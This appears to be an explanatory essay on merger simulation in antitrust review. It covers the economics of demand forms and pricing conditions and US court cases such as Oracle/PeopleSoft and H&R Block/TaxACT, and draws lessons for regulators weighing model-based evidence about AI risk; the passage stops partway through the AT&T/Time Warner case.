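# Lessons from merger simulation for using model-based AI risk evidence in regulation

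## What is merger simulation, and what does it share with AI risk evaluation?

Merger simulation is a method for predicting how prices would change if two competing companies merged. An economist builds a model of the industry, sets its parameters so that it reproduces current prices and sales, and then calculates the new prices with the two companies under one owner. Competition agencies in the United States and Europe have used these simulations since the 1990s, and judges have had to decide how much to trust them.

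Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a problem of much the same shape. They want to know whether a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, and they want to know it before anyone has tried. A competition agency likewise has to rule on a merger while the merger is still a plan. Neither can observe the thing it has to judge, so both fall back on a model of it, and then somebody has to say how much that model is worth as evidence. (The word "model" is awkward here. An AI model is the product under examination; an economic model or a risk model is a tool of prediction.)

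Economists can sometimes predict a merger's effect on prices from past events, with little modelling. *Simulation in Competitive Analysis*, a 2008 handbook chapter by Leonard and Zona, gives the example of two retail chains that want to merge. If their stores compete town by town, an economist can look at what happened to prices when a new store opened near an existing one. Often there is no such natural experiment, and the economist needs a structural model, which derives outcomes from explicit assumptions about how buyers and firms behave. Merger simulation is structural modelling applied to a merger.

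### How merger review works

Agencies review mergers in advance because it is hard for a court to separate two companies once they have combined their factories and sales staff. *FactSheet Mergers*, an older US government leaflet, calls this the "unscrambling of the eggs". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce merger law, explains that under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must give notice of certain large deals and may not close them until a waiting period has run out or the government has ended it early.

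The legal test comes from section 7 of the Clayton Act (*Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*), which forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the agency must show only that harm is likely, not that it is certain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*. Courts call this a "reasonable probability" of harm, according to *New Merger Guidelines Treat a Proposed Merger Like Schrödinger's Cat* (Werden, 2024). Gregory Werden, an economist who spent decades in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, adds that the agencies have therefore compared the most likely future with the merger to the most likely future without it. The agencies cannot observe either future when they make this comparison, and only one of the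 two will happen.

A US agency that wants to stop a merger has to persuade someone else. The Justice Department can only go to federal court. The FTC has traditionally brought two cases at once, seeking a temporary block in federal court and a permanent one before its in-house tribunal (WilmerHale, *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge*, 2026). It has lately moved away from using the tribunal, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, explained that enforcement has more credibility when the final judge "is not the person making the accusation" (quoted in Mondaq, *FTC's New Litigation Strategy Sticks*).

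In the European Union, the European Commission both investigates a merger and decides whether to clear or prohibit it, then defends that decision if the companies challenge it in the EU courts in Luxembourg. The Commission has just rewritten the guidelines it applies. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the new text replaces guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and covers mergers notified after 1 January 2027. When the draft came out in April, Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* (2026) concluded that the underlying legal test had not changed.

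This difference in procedure affects who has to understand a simulation. In an American trial, an economist explains it to a generalist judge, and the other side's economist criticizes it. In Brussels, the authority's own staff, including economists, see it first. Judges see it later, when they review the authority's reasoning.

### Two glues on one shelf

Most merger simulations concern a single kind of harm, which economists call a unilateral effect. Adhesives sold in hardware stores provide an example. In December 2025 the FTC sued to stop Henkel, the German company behind Loctite construction adhesive, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2025) notes that stores typically put the two brands side by side, on a shelf or rack of their own. Only one other firm, Gorilla Glue, had gained even a limited foothold there in the past decade.

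Suppose, using invented numbers, that Loctite's owner raises the price of a tube by fifty cents. Of every hundred customers, ninety still buy it, six switch to Liquid Nails, and four buy something else or nothing. While the brands have separate owners, Loctite's owner loses the profit on all ten customers who leave. It will already have raised the price to the point where the extra money from the ninety no longer makes up for that loss. If one company owns both brands, it earns a profit on the six who switch to Liquid Nails, so a price rise that was unprofitable before the merger becomes profitable.

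The effect is "unilateral" because the merged firm gains from the higher price without coordinating with its remaining rivals. Those rivals may still react. Gorilla Glue, for example, might be able to charge more once its competitors do. Leonard and Zona count this reaction as part of the unilateral effect, and note that people commonly suppose otherwise. If the merger makes a tube cheaper to produce, however, the merged firm has a reason to cut its price. Another common concern about mergers is the coordinated effect, where the firms left in a market find it easier to raise prices together. Leonard and Zona report that economists have used simulation only for unilateral effects, and generally only to predict prices, holding advertising, capacity and research fixed.

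On August 14, 2026, after a seven-day trial, a federal court in New York permanently blocked the $725 million deal. In the FTC's announcement (2026), Daniel Guarnera, who heads its competition bureau, said that anyone who had looked at the shelves could see the merger was a bad deal for Americans. Looking at the shelves may be enough to see the direction of the effect, but not whether prices would rise by one percent or ten, or whether savings in the factory would cancel the increase. Economists broadly agree on the forces at work in a case like this one but disagree about the size of the effect, which merger simulation tries to estimate.

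### Where the method came from

The theory behind merger simulation is much older than its practice. *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation* (Werden, Froeb and Scheffman, 2004) remarks that economists had understood the basic economics of unilateral effects for over a century. The standard model is the Bertrand model, in which a few firms each set their own prices, taking the others' prices into account. In 1985, Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson analyzed what happens in this model when some of the firms merge. For years this theory had little influence on merger enforcement, where the main concern was collusion.

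That changed when the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (1992) issued new Horizontal Merger Guidelines (a horizontal merger is one between competitors) with a separate section on unilateral effects. Werden and colleagues write that simulation then "quickly came into vogue". It helped that economists could now get detailed sales data, much of it from supermarket scanners. Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard, at first with Douglas Zona, developed ways to estimate from such data how shoppers switch between brands, using flexible equations with many parameters. Werden and Luke Froeb instead recommended, at least as a starting point, a simple description of demand with only two parameters. The next section discusses how much those choices matter.

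Werden (1997), in *Simulating the Effects of Differentiated Products Mergers*, argued that the agencies needed merger simulation because relying on market shares had two problems. An agency would draw a boundary around a market, add up the merging firms' shares inside it, and presume harm above a certain level, which the 1992 guidelines set at 35 percent for brands that differ from one another. But nobody had tied any particular share to a particular rise in price. And where products differ only by degrees, the companies can argue endlessly for a wider market and the government for a narrower one. Lawyers still spend their time on such boundaries, as in the Henkel complaint, which explains at length why super glue, caulk, nails and even adhesive sold in buckets fall outside the market for construction adhesive.

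Economists had offered courts estimates of elasticity, the percentage by which sales of a product fall when its price rises by one percent, but judges had trouble interpreting them. In a case about frozen pies, the judge declined to rely on such an estimate, having "no basis for evaluating what a particular elasticity coefficient means". In a case about Kodak film, another judge took an expert's word for what the number implied. Werden wrote that the process was a black box to the courts. Using the elasticities in a simulation would make the reasoning visible, because the expert would have to state each assumption used to predict a price, and the other side could challenge the assumptions one at a time.

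The argument is good, but it came from people with a stake in the method. Werden and Froeb were government economists who built simulations, and Leonard and Zona worked for consulting firms that handled competition cases. Werden reported in 1997 that early uses in investigations had given "encouraging results", but he did not say what he was comparing them with. By 2004 he and his co-authors were more guarded. They called the predictions reasonable but rough, and held that simulation could complement a close study of an industry's facts but not replace it. The method had also reached Europe by then. The Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Merger Control* (2002) mentions a workshop on it that Werden and Froeb organised in May of that year for professionals from competition authorities.

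### What AI regulators have to work with

One form of evidence about dangerous uses of AI is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do given defined tasks, tools and effort. An evaluator might give the model a hundred programs with security flaws and count how many it breaks into.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. If novices with the model complete a laboratory procedure more often than novices with only a search engine, the uplift is the difference between the two groups' completion rates.

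In a simulated misuse scenario, an AI model, or a person using one, attempts a harmful task in an artificial setting, such as a mock company network. Because the setting is artificial, nobody is harmed, but the evaluator has to argue separately that it resembles the real one.

An AI risk model is a chain of estimated steps that links an AI capability to the likelihood and size of a harm. A simple one might multiply the number of people who would attempt some kind of attack each year by the extra share who would succeed with the AI model's help, and by the damage a successful attack does.

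Of these, the risk model is most like a merger simulation, because it ends in a statement about harm in the world. The other three are measurements. A capability evaluation score is much like the elasticity in the frozen pie case. It is relevant and perhaps quite precise, but has no obvious meaning to the person who must decide. A regulator who learns that an AI model completed sixty percent of a set of hacking tasks still has to work out what that implies for anybody's network. Either the regulator trusts an expert's judgement on that, as the Kodak judge did, or somebody writes down the steps from the score to the harm.

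Both kinds of prediction also assume that some things stay the same. According to Werden and colleagues, computing the effect of a merger is straightforward provided that the same model of how competitors interact holds before and after it. The evaluator of an AI model must similarly assume that test results carry over to people with other tools, more time and worse intentions.

### Admissibility, weight, burden and standard

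Lawyers keep apart some notions that everyday talk about "good evidence" runs together, and the court decisions make little sense without them.

Admissibility is whether a court will consider a piece of evidence. In US federal courts, the judge decides whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*. The testimony must be based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Weight is how much the evidence counts once it is admitted. A court can admit two simulations of the same merger that contradict each other, and whoever decides the facts then chooses which, if either, to believe. When the European Commission decides a merger case, no judge screens the evidence first, so disputes there about simulations are mostly about weight. The same will probably be true for AI regulators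 that make their own decisions.

The burden of proof determines who must prove a point, and the standard of proof determines how convincingly they must prove it. In US merger cases the agency bears the burden, but since a 1963 Supreme Court decision, high enough market shares create a presumption that a merger is illegal, which the companies must then rebut. The US standard, from section 7 case law, is "reasonable probability". The April 2026 draft of the new EU guidelines gives the standard as "more likely than not", according to Chambers' *Draft Merger Guidelines Out*. The standard applies to the case as a whole. Werden and colleagues stressed this point for simulation, arguing that it should not be held to a higher degree of certainty than the other analysis in the same case.

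Suppose the FTC's economist had simulated the glue merger and predicted a price rise of eight percent, while Henkel's economist had predicted one percent. The judge admits both simulations and finds them equally believable. If no other evidence decides the case, the agency loses because it has the burden of proof. The burden matters in the same way for AI, where the stakes are larger. Suppose an evaluation leaves it unclear whether a model could help with an attack. The same result would keep the model off the market if the law makes the developer show that it is safe, but would allow its release if the law makes the regulator show that it is dangerous.

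When courts first had to deal with merger simulation, it had hardly any record of correct predictions, which made it difficult to assess. A Department of Justice workshop paper acknowledged that the models are "necessarily unrealistic" and that there was little evidence on whether they could predict the effects of real mergers. Werden and colleagues concluded that one has to judge a simulation by how the economist built it, a process they described as at least as much art as science. Courts and agencies have been making that judgement for some thirty years, often recording their reasons. AI regulators are starting to make it about evaluations and risk models that also have little record behind them. What made decision-makers trust or distrust merger simulations, and can those reasons guide AI regulators?

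## How does a simulation turn market data into a predicted price rise?

Werden divides a merger simulation into a front end and a back end. In the front end, the economist estimates how buyers switch between products when prices change. In the back end, the economist fits those estimates to current prices and market shares, works out what each product must cost to make, and solves for the prices firms would choose after the merger.

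Market data don't determine every step, so the economist also has to assume how the firms compete and how buyers would respond to prices that nobody has charged. Two standard assumptions about buyers can give predictions that differ by a factor of five, even with the same data.

### Choosing a model and fitting it

Economists mostly agree on which model of competition suits which kind of market, according to *Merger Simulation in Competition Policy* (Budzinski and Ruhmer, 2009). They use the Bertrand model for brands that differ from one another. They prefer the Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities, for nearly identical goods such as crude oil or vitamins. They use auction models for goods bought by tender, such as specialised mining equipment. Most simulations of consumer goods use the Bertrand model. The economist looks for an equilibrium, a set of prices at which no firm could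 earn more by changing its own prices while the others kept theirs.

The analyst then chooses a demand form, an equation that gives the sales of every product at any set of prices, and four forms are common. With linear demand, a product loses the same number of units for each extra dollar on its price. With constant-elasticity demand, it loses the same percentage of its sales for each one-percent rise in price. Logit demand comes from a model in which each buyer picks the one product they like best. The Almost Ideal Demand System (AIDS) is a more flexible set of equations that is consistent with the theory of consumer choice.

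Some demand forms restrict how customers can switch between brands. In simple logit demand, customers who leave one brand divide among the others in proportion to their market shares. Shapiro (1996), who then headed economics at the Antitrust Division, gives an example in which Brand A has 25 percent of a market and Brand B has 15 percent. Brand B gets 15 of every 75 customers who leave Brand A, a diversion ratio of 20 percent. If half the customers who leave Brand A stop buying altogether, the ratio falls to 10 percent.

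An economist can use simple logit with very little data, but may miss that two products are very similar. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) simulates common ownership of the book *Dopamine Detox* and various other books. For two books in the same genre, simple logit predicts price rises of 3 and 3.7 percent. A model that uses readers' reviews to measure how similar the books are predicts 5.6 and 8.9 percent.

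The economist then calibrates the model. According to Werden and colleagues, the usual practice is to average prices and shares over the most recent year and set the parameters so that the model reproduces them. The economist estimates elasticities from scanner data if the data are good enough, and otherwise from surveys, marketing studies and the firms' margins. Since the parameters were chosen to match current prices, the match is no evidence that the model is right. A more informative test is how well the model would have predicted the market's response to a past shock, such as a new product or a jump in costs.

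Scanner data also record what shoppers pay, while the merging manufacturers usually sell to shops, so the economist has to assume something about how retailers set prices. In a 1995 merger of two large American bakers, Werden concluded that shops added a constant percentage to the wholesale price, which made the adjustment easy. The assumption can matter more in other cases. If each shop had a local monopoly and already charged the most profitable price, a merger of its suppliers might not change the shelf price at all.

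### The pricing condition, before and after

Take two brands of glue with separate owners. Brand 1 sells q₁ tubes at a price of p₁, each tube costs c₁ to make, and the brand loses s₁ sales for each dollar added to its price. Before the merger, its owner sets the price so that

q₁ = s₁ × (p₁ − c₁)

The left side of the equation is the gain from charging slightly more for the tubes that still sell, and the right side is the profit lost on the customers who leave. When the two sides are equal, a small price change in either direction adds nothing to profit. Economists call this equality a first-order condition.

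If the same company owns Brand 2, the condition for Brand 1 becomes

q₁ + s₁ × D × (p₂ − c₂) = s₁ × (p₁ − c₁)

Here D is the diversion ratio from Brand 1 to Brand 2, and p₂ − c₂ is the profit on a tube of Brand 2. The added term is the profit the merged firm recovers when customers switch from Brand 1 to Brand 2. Miller, Remer and colleagues (2016), in *Pass-Through and the Prediction of Merger Price Effects*, interpret it as an opportunity cost, because each sale of one brand may mean losing a sale of the other. Brand 2 has a matching condition, and the conditions for the remaining rivals don't change. All the prices affect each other, so a computer solves the conditions together.

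The pre-merger condition has another use. Outsiders seldom know what a firm's products cost to make, but they can rearrange the condition to find out what the cost would have to be:

c₁ = p₁ − q₁/s₁

If Brand 1 sells 100 tubes at $10 and would lose 20 sales by raising its price by a dollar, its elasticity is 2 (ignoring the minus sign). For a firm with one product, the margin is always one divided by the elasticity, so Brand 1's margin is 0.5 and its marginal cost must be $5.

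The economist can check this inferred cost against the company's accounts. If the accounts show a cost of $8 a tube, the firm is charging much less than the Bertrand model implies, and Werden and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reliably predict future prices if it cannot explain current ones. Sometimes the inferred cost is negative, which is impossible. For example, a $10 product with an elasticity of 0.8 would need a marginal cost of minus $2.50. Werden found that negative costs typically occurred for small brands whose owners were keeping prices low to win customers, and he advised leaving such brands out of the simulation. If the costs look wrong for every product, the problem is more likely to be in the demand estimates or the choice of model.

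In most simulations, the economist also assumes that a firm's marginal cost does not change with its output. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) counts this and Bertrand pricing among the method's strong assumptions, which may have important consequences for its predictions.

### One market, two predictions

Suppose that both brands are in the position just described. Each sells 100 tubes at $10, and each tube costs $5 to make. If one brand raises its price by $1, it loses 20 customers, and four of them go to the other brand because the diversion ratio is 0.2. If both brands raise their prices by $1, each loses 20 customers and gains four, for a net loss of 16.

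With linear demand, the net loss is 16 tubes per dollar however high the price goes. If the merged firm adds x dollars to both prices, it earns (5 + x) × (100 − 16x) on each brand. This is largest when x is 0.625, so the price goes up by 6.25 percent. For any margin m and diversion ratio D, the predicted rise is

mD / (2(1 − D))

With constant-elasticity demand, the starting point is identical. Each brand has an elasticity of 2 when it raises its price alone, and 1.6 when both prices rise together. The difference is that the elasticity remains 1.6 at every price. The merged firm's best margin is therefore one divided by 1.6, or 62.5 percent. The $5 cost has to be the other 37.5 percent of the price, which makes the price $13.33, a rise of 33 percent. The general formula is

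mD / (1 − m − D)

The two calculations are the same in everything an economist could observe in this market today, but they differ in what would happen at higher prices. At $13.33, each brand would sell about 63 tubes under constant-elasticity demand and about 47 under linear demand. With linear demand, the merged firm would earn less at that price than the two companies earned before they merged.

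The demand form also determines how much the other inputs matter. With the margin at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Diversion ratio | Price rise, linear demand | Price rise, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 10.7% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 200% |

If a survey put the diversion ratio at 0.3 when it was really 0.2, the error would add about four percentage points to the linear prediction and 42 to the constant-elasticity prediction. At a diversion ratio of 0.5, the constant-elasticity formula divides by zero. The elasticity for the two brands together has then fallen to one, so the merged firm could always earn more by raising its price. Shapiro noted that assuming constant elasticity becomes "logically untenable" as the margin (m) and the diversion ratio (D) approach a total of one.

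Both formulas are Shapiro's. They apply to two matching brands, each its owner's only product, and leave out any response from rivals. *Mergers with Differentiated Products* (Shapiro 1995), a speech, gave only the constant-elasticity formula, which Shapiro had used for a rough estimate in a merger involving waterjets. He cautioned that it would predict too large a price rise if buyers became more sensitive to price as prices rose. In the article a few months later, he added the linear formula and showed that, for a margin of 0.4 and a diversion ratio of 0.2, it predicted a rise of 5 percent, while the constant-elasticity formula predicted 20 percent. He was "keenly aware" of the gap and called it a warning, but still held that margins and diversion ratios were the right things to investigate. He added that the Antitrust Division had used linear or logit demand in its recent cases.

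### Why data rarely reveal the shape of demand

Werden and colleagues explain why an economist can seldom tell from the data which demand form is right. They drew linear, logit, AIDS and constant-elasticity demand curves that all pass through the same point, where the price is 4, equal to marginal cost, and the elasticity is 2. They then calculated the price that a monopolist would charge. It was 5 with linear demand and 8 with constant elasticity, with the other two forms in between. Near the starting price, however, the four curves almost coincide, so an economist who had seen only prices close to 4 could not tell which curve the market was on. Real data also have so much noise and so little variation in price that Werden and colleagues thought it almost certain that there would be no case in which the data could show which form was right.

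An elasticity or a diversion ratio describes the slope of demand at today's prices. The size of a price rise also depends on curvature, which is how the slope changes as prices move. *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026) notes that slopes alone do not identify curvature. But each common demand form fixes the curvature in advance, even if the economist has no view about it.

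Pass-through, the amount by which a firm raises its price when its costs go up by a dollar, depends on the curvature of demand, so past cost changes might reveal that curvature. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on artificial markets in which they knew the true demand. When they measured pass-through perfectly, a method that used it directly beat simulations with the wrong demand form in 93 percent of mergers. The advantage disappeared when they added large measurement errors. Using pass-through only to choose among the standard demand forms was more robust. Valletti and Zenger, who have both worked at the European Commission, consider the direct method's data requirements "typically insurmountable" in real cases (*Mergers with Differentiated Products*, 2021).

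They suggest treating linear demand as a reasonable lower bound and constant elasticity as an upper one. This shows the uncertainty, but a range from 6 to 33 percent may not help much with a decision. Werden and colleagues suggest that each side choose the demand form least favourable to its case, so an agency would use linear or logit demand. If the predicted rise is still large, the choice of form can't be the reason.

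Linear demand equations can predict negative sales at high prices. In the model from *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026), consumers stop buying a product at different prices, so its sales cannot fall below zero. As consumers drop out, the curvature of demand and the pattern of switching between products change, so the model has to recalculate both at every price it tries.

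### Why the model predicts a rise, and how savings enter

The added term in the merged firm's pricing condition is positive whenever some customers would switch between the two brands and the brand they switch to earns a profit. No set of market data could make it negative. In the glue example, at the old prices, the left side rises from 100 to 120 while the right side stays at 100, so the merged firm can gain by raising its price. Rivals' responses usually push the merged firm's prices up a little further.

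A simulation that assumes no cost savings will predict some price rise for any merger between competitors. Werden and colleagues call this a "foregone conclusion" and regard the size of the rise as the real issue. They add that a prediction close to zero cannot meaningfully be distinguished from zero.

To account for cost savings, the economist enters a lower marginal cost. Savings on fixed costs, such as a head office, do not affect the calculated price. Shapiro would count only savings that the firms could not achieve without merging.

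In the glue example, a saving of fifty cents a tube reduces the predicted price rise from 63 cents to 38 cents with linear demand, and from $3.33 to $2.00 with constant elasticity. Constant elasticity therefore predicts both a larger price rise and a larger reduction from the same saving. A company that argues for linear demand to keep the predicted rise small cannot then claim that it would pass most of its savings on to customers.

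Werden proposed calculating how far marginal cost would have to fall to keep prices unchanged. This avoids the problem of curvature, because if prices do not move, it doesn't matter how buyers would behave at other prices. For the two glue brands, marginal cost would have to fall by $1.25 a tube, a quarter of the production cost, whatever the demand form. An agency can compare this with the savings that the companies say they will make.

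Simulations usually leave out new competitors and redesigned products, so the economist has to consider them separately. In the merger of the bakers Interstate and Continental, the Justice Department's model predicted price rises of 5 to 15 percent for the companies' premium white bread in Los Angeles and Chicago. The department then looked at whether another baker could start competing with them. It concluded that the cost of promoting a brand and setting up delivery routes made this unlikely, and the companies agreed to sell some of their brands.

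### Upward pricing pressure

Agencies often use a shortcut that stops before the new prices. The added term in the merged firm's condition, divided by the number of sales lost per dollar, is

D × (p₂ − c₂)

This is the upward pricing pressure on Brand 1. For the glue brands it is 0.2 × $5, or one dollar a tube. The merger affects the firm's pricing much as a tax of a dollar a tube would, and Valletti and Zenger describe it as a "tax on competing". As a share of the price, here 10 percent, it is called the gross upward pricing pressure index, or GUPPI. To calculate it, an agency needs only the current diversion ratio, the partner's current margin and the two current prices. It does not have to assume the curvature of demand or define the market.

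How much the tax raises the price depends on pass-through, and so again on the curvature of demand. The GUPPI also leaves out a feedback effect. Once the price of Brand 2 rises, each customer who switches to it from Brand 1 brings in more profit, which gives the merged firm more reason to raise the price of Brand 1. The cost reduction needed to hold prices steady includes this effect, and is 12.5 percent of the price in the glue example. Valletti and Zenger suggest using the GUPPI and this figure as the ends of a cautious range for the price rise. But the simple linear formula gives only 6.25 percent here, so the range is not always as cautious as they intend.

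### When firms negotiate or bid

The Bertrand model assumes that a firm announces a price and buyers take it or leave it. Many businesses instead negotiate with their suppliers. In a Nash bargaining model, the two sides settle on the price that maximizes

(buyer's gain)^λ × (seller's gain)^(1 − λ)

Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get if the talks failed. The buyer's bargaining power is λ, which ranges from zero to one. After a merger, some of the business the seller would lose if the talks failed would go to its other brand, so it can hold out for a higher price. Panhans and Taragin (2022), in *Consequences of Model Choice in Predicting Horizontal Merger Effects*, show that their bargaining model becomes the Bertrand model when λ is zero, and that the merger has no effect when λ is one. Bargaining power is hard to measure, and in one application they set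 it at 0.5. Sheu and Taragin (2017), in *Simulating Mergers in a Vertical Supply Chain with Bargaining*, extend the approach to suppliers who bargain with retailers that compete for shoppers, using data on prices, margins and market shares.

In an auction, the bidding rules determine the price. Werden and Froeb (2008) point out that auction models specify these rules, whereas a Bertrand model describes only the outcome of competition. Suppose three equally good suppliers bid for a contract that would cost them $80, $90 and $110 to fulfil. The $80 supplier wins by bidding just under $90. If it merges with the $90 supplier, the merged firm can win by bidding just under $110. A merger between the $90 and $110 suppliers would not change the price for this buyer, because the $80 supplier would still win against a rival at $90. To predict an average price rise, the economist estimates how often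 the merging firms would be a buyer's top two choices. An FTC speech describes how an auction model was used for a proposed merger of two drugstore chains, Rite Aid and Revco.

It is often unclear which of these models fits a market where businesses buy from one another. Panhans and Taragin, both economists at the FTC, compared them in about 450,000 artificial markets. They first gave each model the same demand estimates and inferred the costs. The median harm to buyers was 39 percent lower with bargaining than with Bertrand, and 44 percent lower with an auction. They then gave each model an observed profit margin and inferred the demand. The auction still predicted 29 percent less harm than Bertrand, but bargaining now predicted 15 percent more. If a seller earns a high margin even though buyers have bargaining power, this implies that the buyers have few good alternatives, which makes a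 merger more harmful. Two economists who agreed that prices came from bargaining could therefore disagree about whether to predict more or less harm than Bertrand does, if one trusted the demand estimates and the other trusted the company's accounts.

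## Why have US courts accepted some merger simulations and rejected others?

The US Justice Department took large mergers to trial in 2004, 2011 and 2018, and each time it offered the judge a simulation. Its economists used an auction model in 2004, a Bertrand model with linear demand in 2011 and a Nash bargaining model in 2018. Only the judge in 2011 gave the simulation any weight, and that was also the only one of the three cases the department won. The judges said less about whether each model suited its market than about its inputs. They wanted to know where the numbers had come from and whether the other evidence supported the simulation's results.

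### Oracle and PeopleSoft

In June 2003, Oracle offered to buy PeopleSoft. Oracle, PeopleSoft and the German company SAP all sold software that large organizations use to manage their staff and accounts. Buyers negotiated each sale separately, and the discounts were large. The Justice Department's economist, Preston McAfee, had unusually detailed evidence about those negotiations because Oracle's salespeople had to fill in a form explaining why they needed a discount.

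McAfee studied 25 forms in which the salesperson had named PeopleSoft as the reason. He then compared sales statistically and found that Oracle's discounts were 9.7 percentage points larger when PeopleSoft was competing, or 13.6 points in a larger sample. Finally, he simulated the merger as an English auction, in which sellers keep improving their offers until only one is left. He entered market shares and the sellers' success rates in head-to-head contests. He also assumed how much of the software's value goes to the buyer, trying five figures between 50 and 90 percent. The model predicted price increases of 5 to 11 percent for financial software and 13 to 30 percent for personnel software.

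Another government economist, Kenneth Elzinga, had calculated the market shares for "high function" software sold in the United States to large, complex organizations, counting only Oracle, PeopleSoft and SAP as sellers. Judge Vaughn Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this market in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order Thereon*. He found that software makers sold the same programs to customers of all sizes, and that smaller firms such as Lawson and companies that ran customers' payrolls for them were also competitors. He also found that the market was worldwide. Elzinga had helped invent a standard test for the geographic reach of a market. He conceded that it indicated a worldwide market here, but argued that it did not suit this business.

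Walker then dismissed the simulation in two sentences, reasoning that its results were unreliable because the market shares used in it were unreliable. He did not find that the predicted price rise was too high. Nor did he say what the model would have predicted with better shares, because neither side had offered complete figures for the market he had found. "The court cannot furnish its own statistics," he wrote. Oracle had put the merged company's share of worldwide personnel software at about 14 percent, which would presumably have made the predicted rise much smaller.

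Oracle had also attacked the choice of an auction model, arguing that its customers were powerful negotiators who controlled what each seller knew, rather than buyers who simply collected bids. The U.S. Department of Justice answered with an example in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Exclude Testimony* (2004). Oracle's managers had approved a 65 percent discount for GAF Materials. Seventeen days later, after a day in the customer's office bidding against PeopleSoft's team, the sales team asked for 77 percent. The next day it asked for 85 percent. The department added that Frederick Warren-Boulton, one of Oracle's own experts, had supported auction theory as the way to analyze this merger.

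Oracle's main objection to the model was McAfee's assumption that every seller knew how the buyer valued each rival product. McAfee testified that dropping this assumption would raise the prediction in some ways and lower it in others, with little overall effect. Walker described Oracle's criticism of the auction model but did not rule on it.

Walker was more concerned that the government had not measured how many buyers saw Oracle and PeopleSoft as their first and second choices, since its theory was that many did. The discount forms proved that the two companies fought hard over customers, which nobody disputed, but did not show whether SAP fought just as hard. According to its records for one quarter of 2003, Oracle lost 54 percent of its contests with PeopleSoft and 53 percent of its contests with SAP. Diversion ratios would have measured directly where each company's customers would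 otherwise have gone, but both government economists admitted that they had not tried to calculate any. Elzinga said such figures would be unreliable because sellers charged each customer a different price. Walker was not persuaded, partly because Elzinga had not examined the discounts that SAP and PeopleSoft gave.

### H&R Block and TaxACT

Seven years later, Warren-Boulton was the government's economist in a case about tax preparation software. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had 62 percent of the market. H&R Block, with 16 percent, wanted to buy TaxACT, with 13 percent. TaxACT had built its business on free products. In the mid-2000s it offered every taxpayer a free federal return through a scheme backed by the tax authority. Other companies matched the offer, and then H&R Block, Intuit and others successfully lobbied the authority to restrict such offers.

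Judge Howell (2011), in *United States of America v. H&R Block, Inc. et al*, blocked the merger. Warren-Boulton had cautiously assumed linear demand in his simulation, so the defence had little to gain from attacking that assumption. The two sides argued mostly about the diversion ratios.

Warren-Boulton had estimated the diversion ratios in two ways. From market shares, he calculated that 12 percent of the customers leaving TaxACT would go to H&R Block, and that 14 percent of those leaving H&R Block would go to TaxACT. His second estimate used tax records that showed how people changed filing methods from year to year. But people often switch for reasons other than price. Someone whose taxes have become complicated may give up on software and hire an accountant. H&R Block's documents suggested that more than half of the moves from software to a human preparer had nothing to do with price,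 so Warren-Boulton counted only half of them. This gave a diversion ratio of 12 percent in both directions.

With the ratios based on market share, the model predicted that TaxACT's price would rise by 12.2 percent and H&R Block's by 2.5 percent. With the ratios based on tax records, it predicted rises of 10.5 and 2.2 percent. The predicted rise is larger for TaxACT because its product was cheaper. TaxACT earned about half of H&R Block's software revenue from about three-quarters as many returns, so a customer who switched from TaxACT to H&R Block would bring in about 50 percent more revenue.

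The defence objected that switching between years is not the same as diversion, and that halving one of the figures was unjustified. Howell agreed that the halving looked imprecise. But Warren-Boulton reported that the model still predicted significant harm without it. He also had the version based on market shares. The defence called that version circular, because he had used the switching data to help define the market in which he measured the shares. Howell answered that her own finding about the market did not depend on his analysis.

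The defence also objected that, without cost savings, the model would predict a price rise for any merger of competitors. Warren-Boulton agreed, but called this a strength because economic theory predicts the same. When the defence complained that the model left out marketing and innovation, he replied that every model simplifies and that there was no reason to think these factors would cancel the price rise. Finally, the defence objected that the model would never predict a company giving its product away, although free products were common in this business. Warren-Boulton pointed out that many customers who start with a free product later pay for something else, such as a state tax return. A "free" customer therefore brings in some revenue on average, and the model included that revenue.

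Most of these objections would apply to almost any merger simulation, so accepting them would probably have ruled out nearly all such evidence. Howell concluded that the model was "an imprecise tool" but had some value as evidence, and that its results tended to confirm what she had found from documents and testimony. For example, H&R Block's documents showed that it had lowered its prices and changed its free offers in response to competition from TaxACT.

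Even so, Howell would have blocked the merger without the simulation. She had already found that the merger would make it easier for H&R Block and Intuit to keep prices up together, and she wrote that she did not need to reach the question of unilateral effects.

She was stricter with the companies' own predictions. They promised to hold TaxACT's prices for three years, but she replied that removing features or marketing the product less could have much the same effect as a price rise. They also forecast large savings, most of which she refused to count, partly because TaxACT's figures rested on its managers' judgement and no outsider could check them. H&R Block had also missed its forecast of the savings from an earlier acquisition. She was stricter with the companies in large part because they had to rebut the presumption of harm from high market shares.

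### AT&T and Time Warner

The government had no such presumption to rely on in 2018. AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, wanted to buy Time Warner, whose Turner division owned channels such as CNN and TNT. This was a vertical merger, between a supplier and its customer, so it did not immediately change any company's market share. The government therefore had to show from the facts of the case that harm was likely.

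Its theory concerned blackouts, in which a cable company loses Turner's channels because the two cannot agree on a fee. During a blackout, Turner loses fees and advertising revenue, and the cable company risks losing subscribers. Some of those subscribers would switch to DirecTV, which the merged company would own, so the merged company would lose less from a blackout than Turner had before the merger. Turner could therefore hold out for a higher fee. Carl Shapiro, whose formulas appeared in the previous section, estimated the fee increase with a Nash bargaining model.

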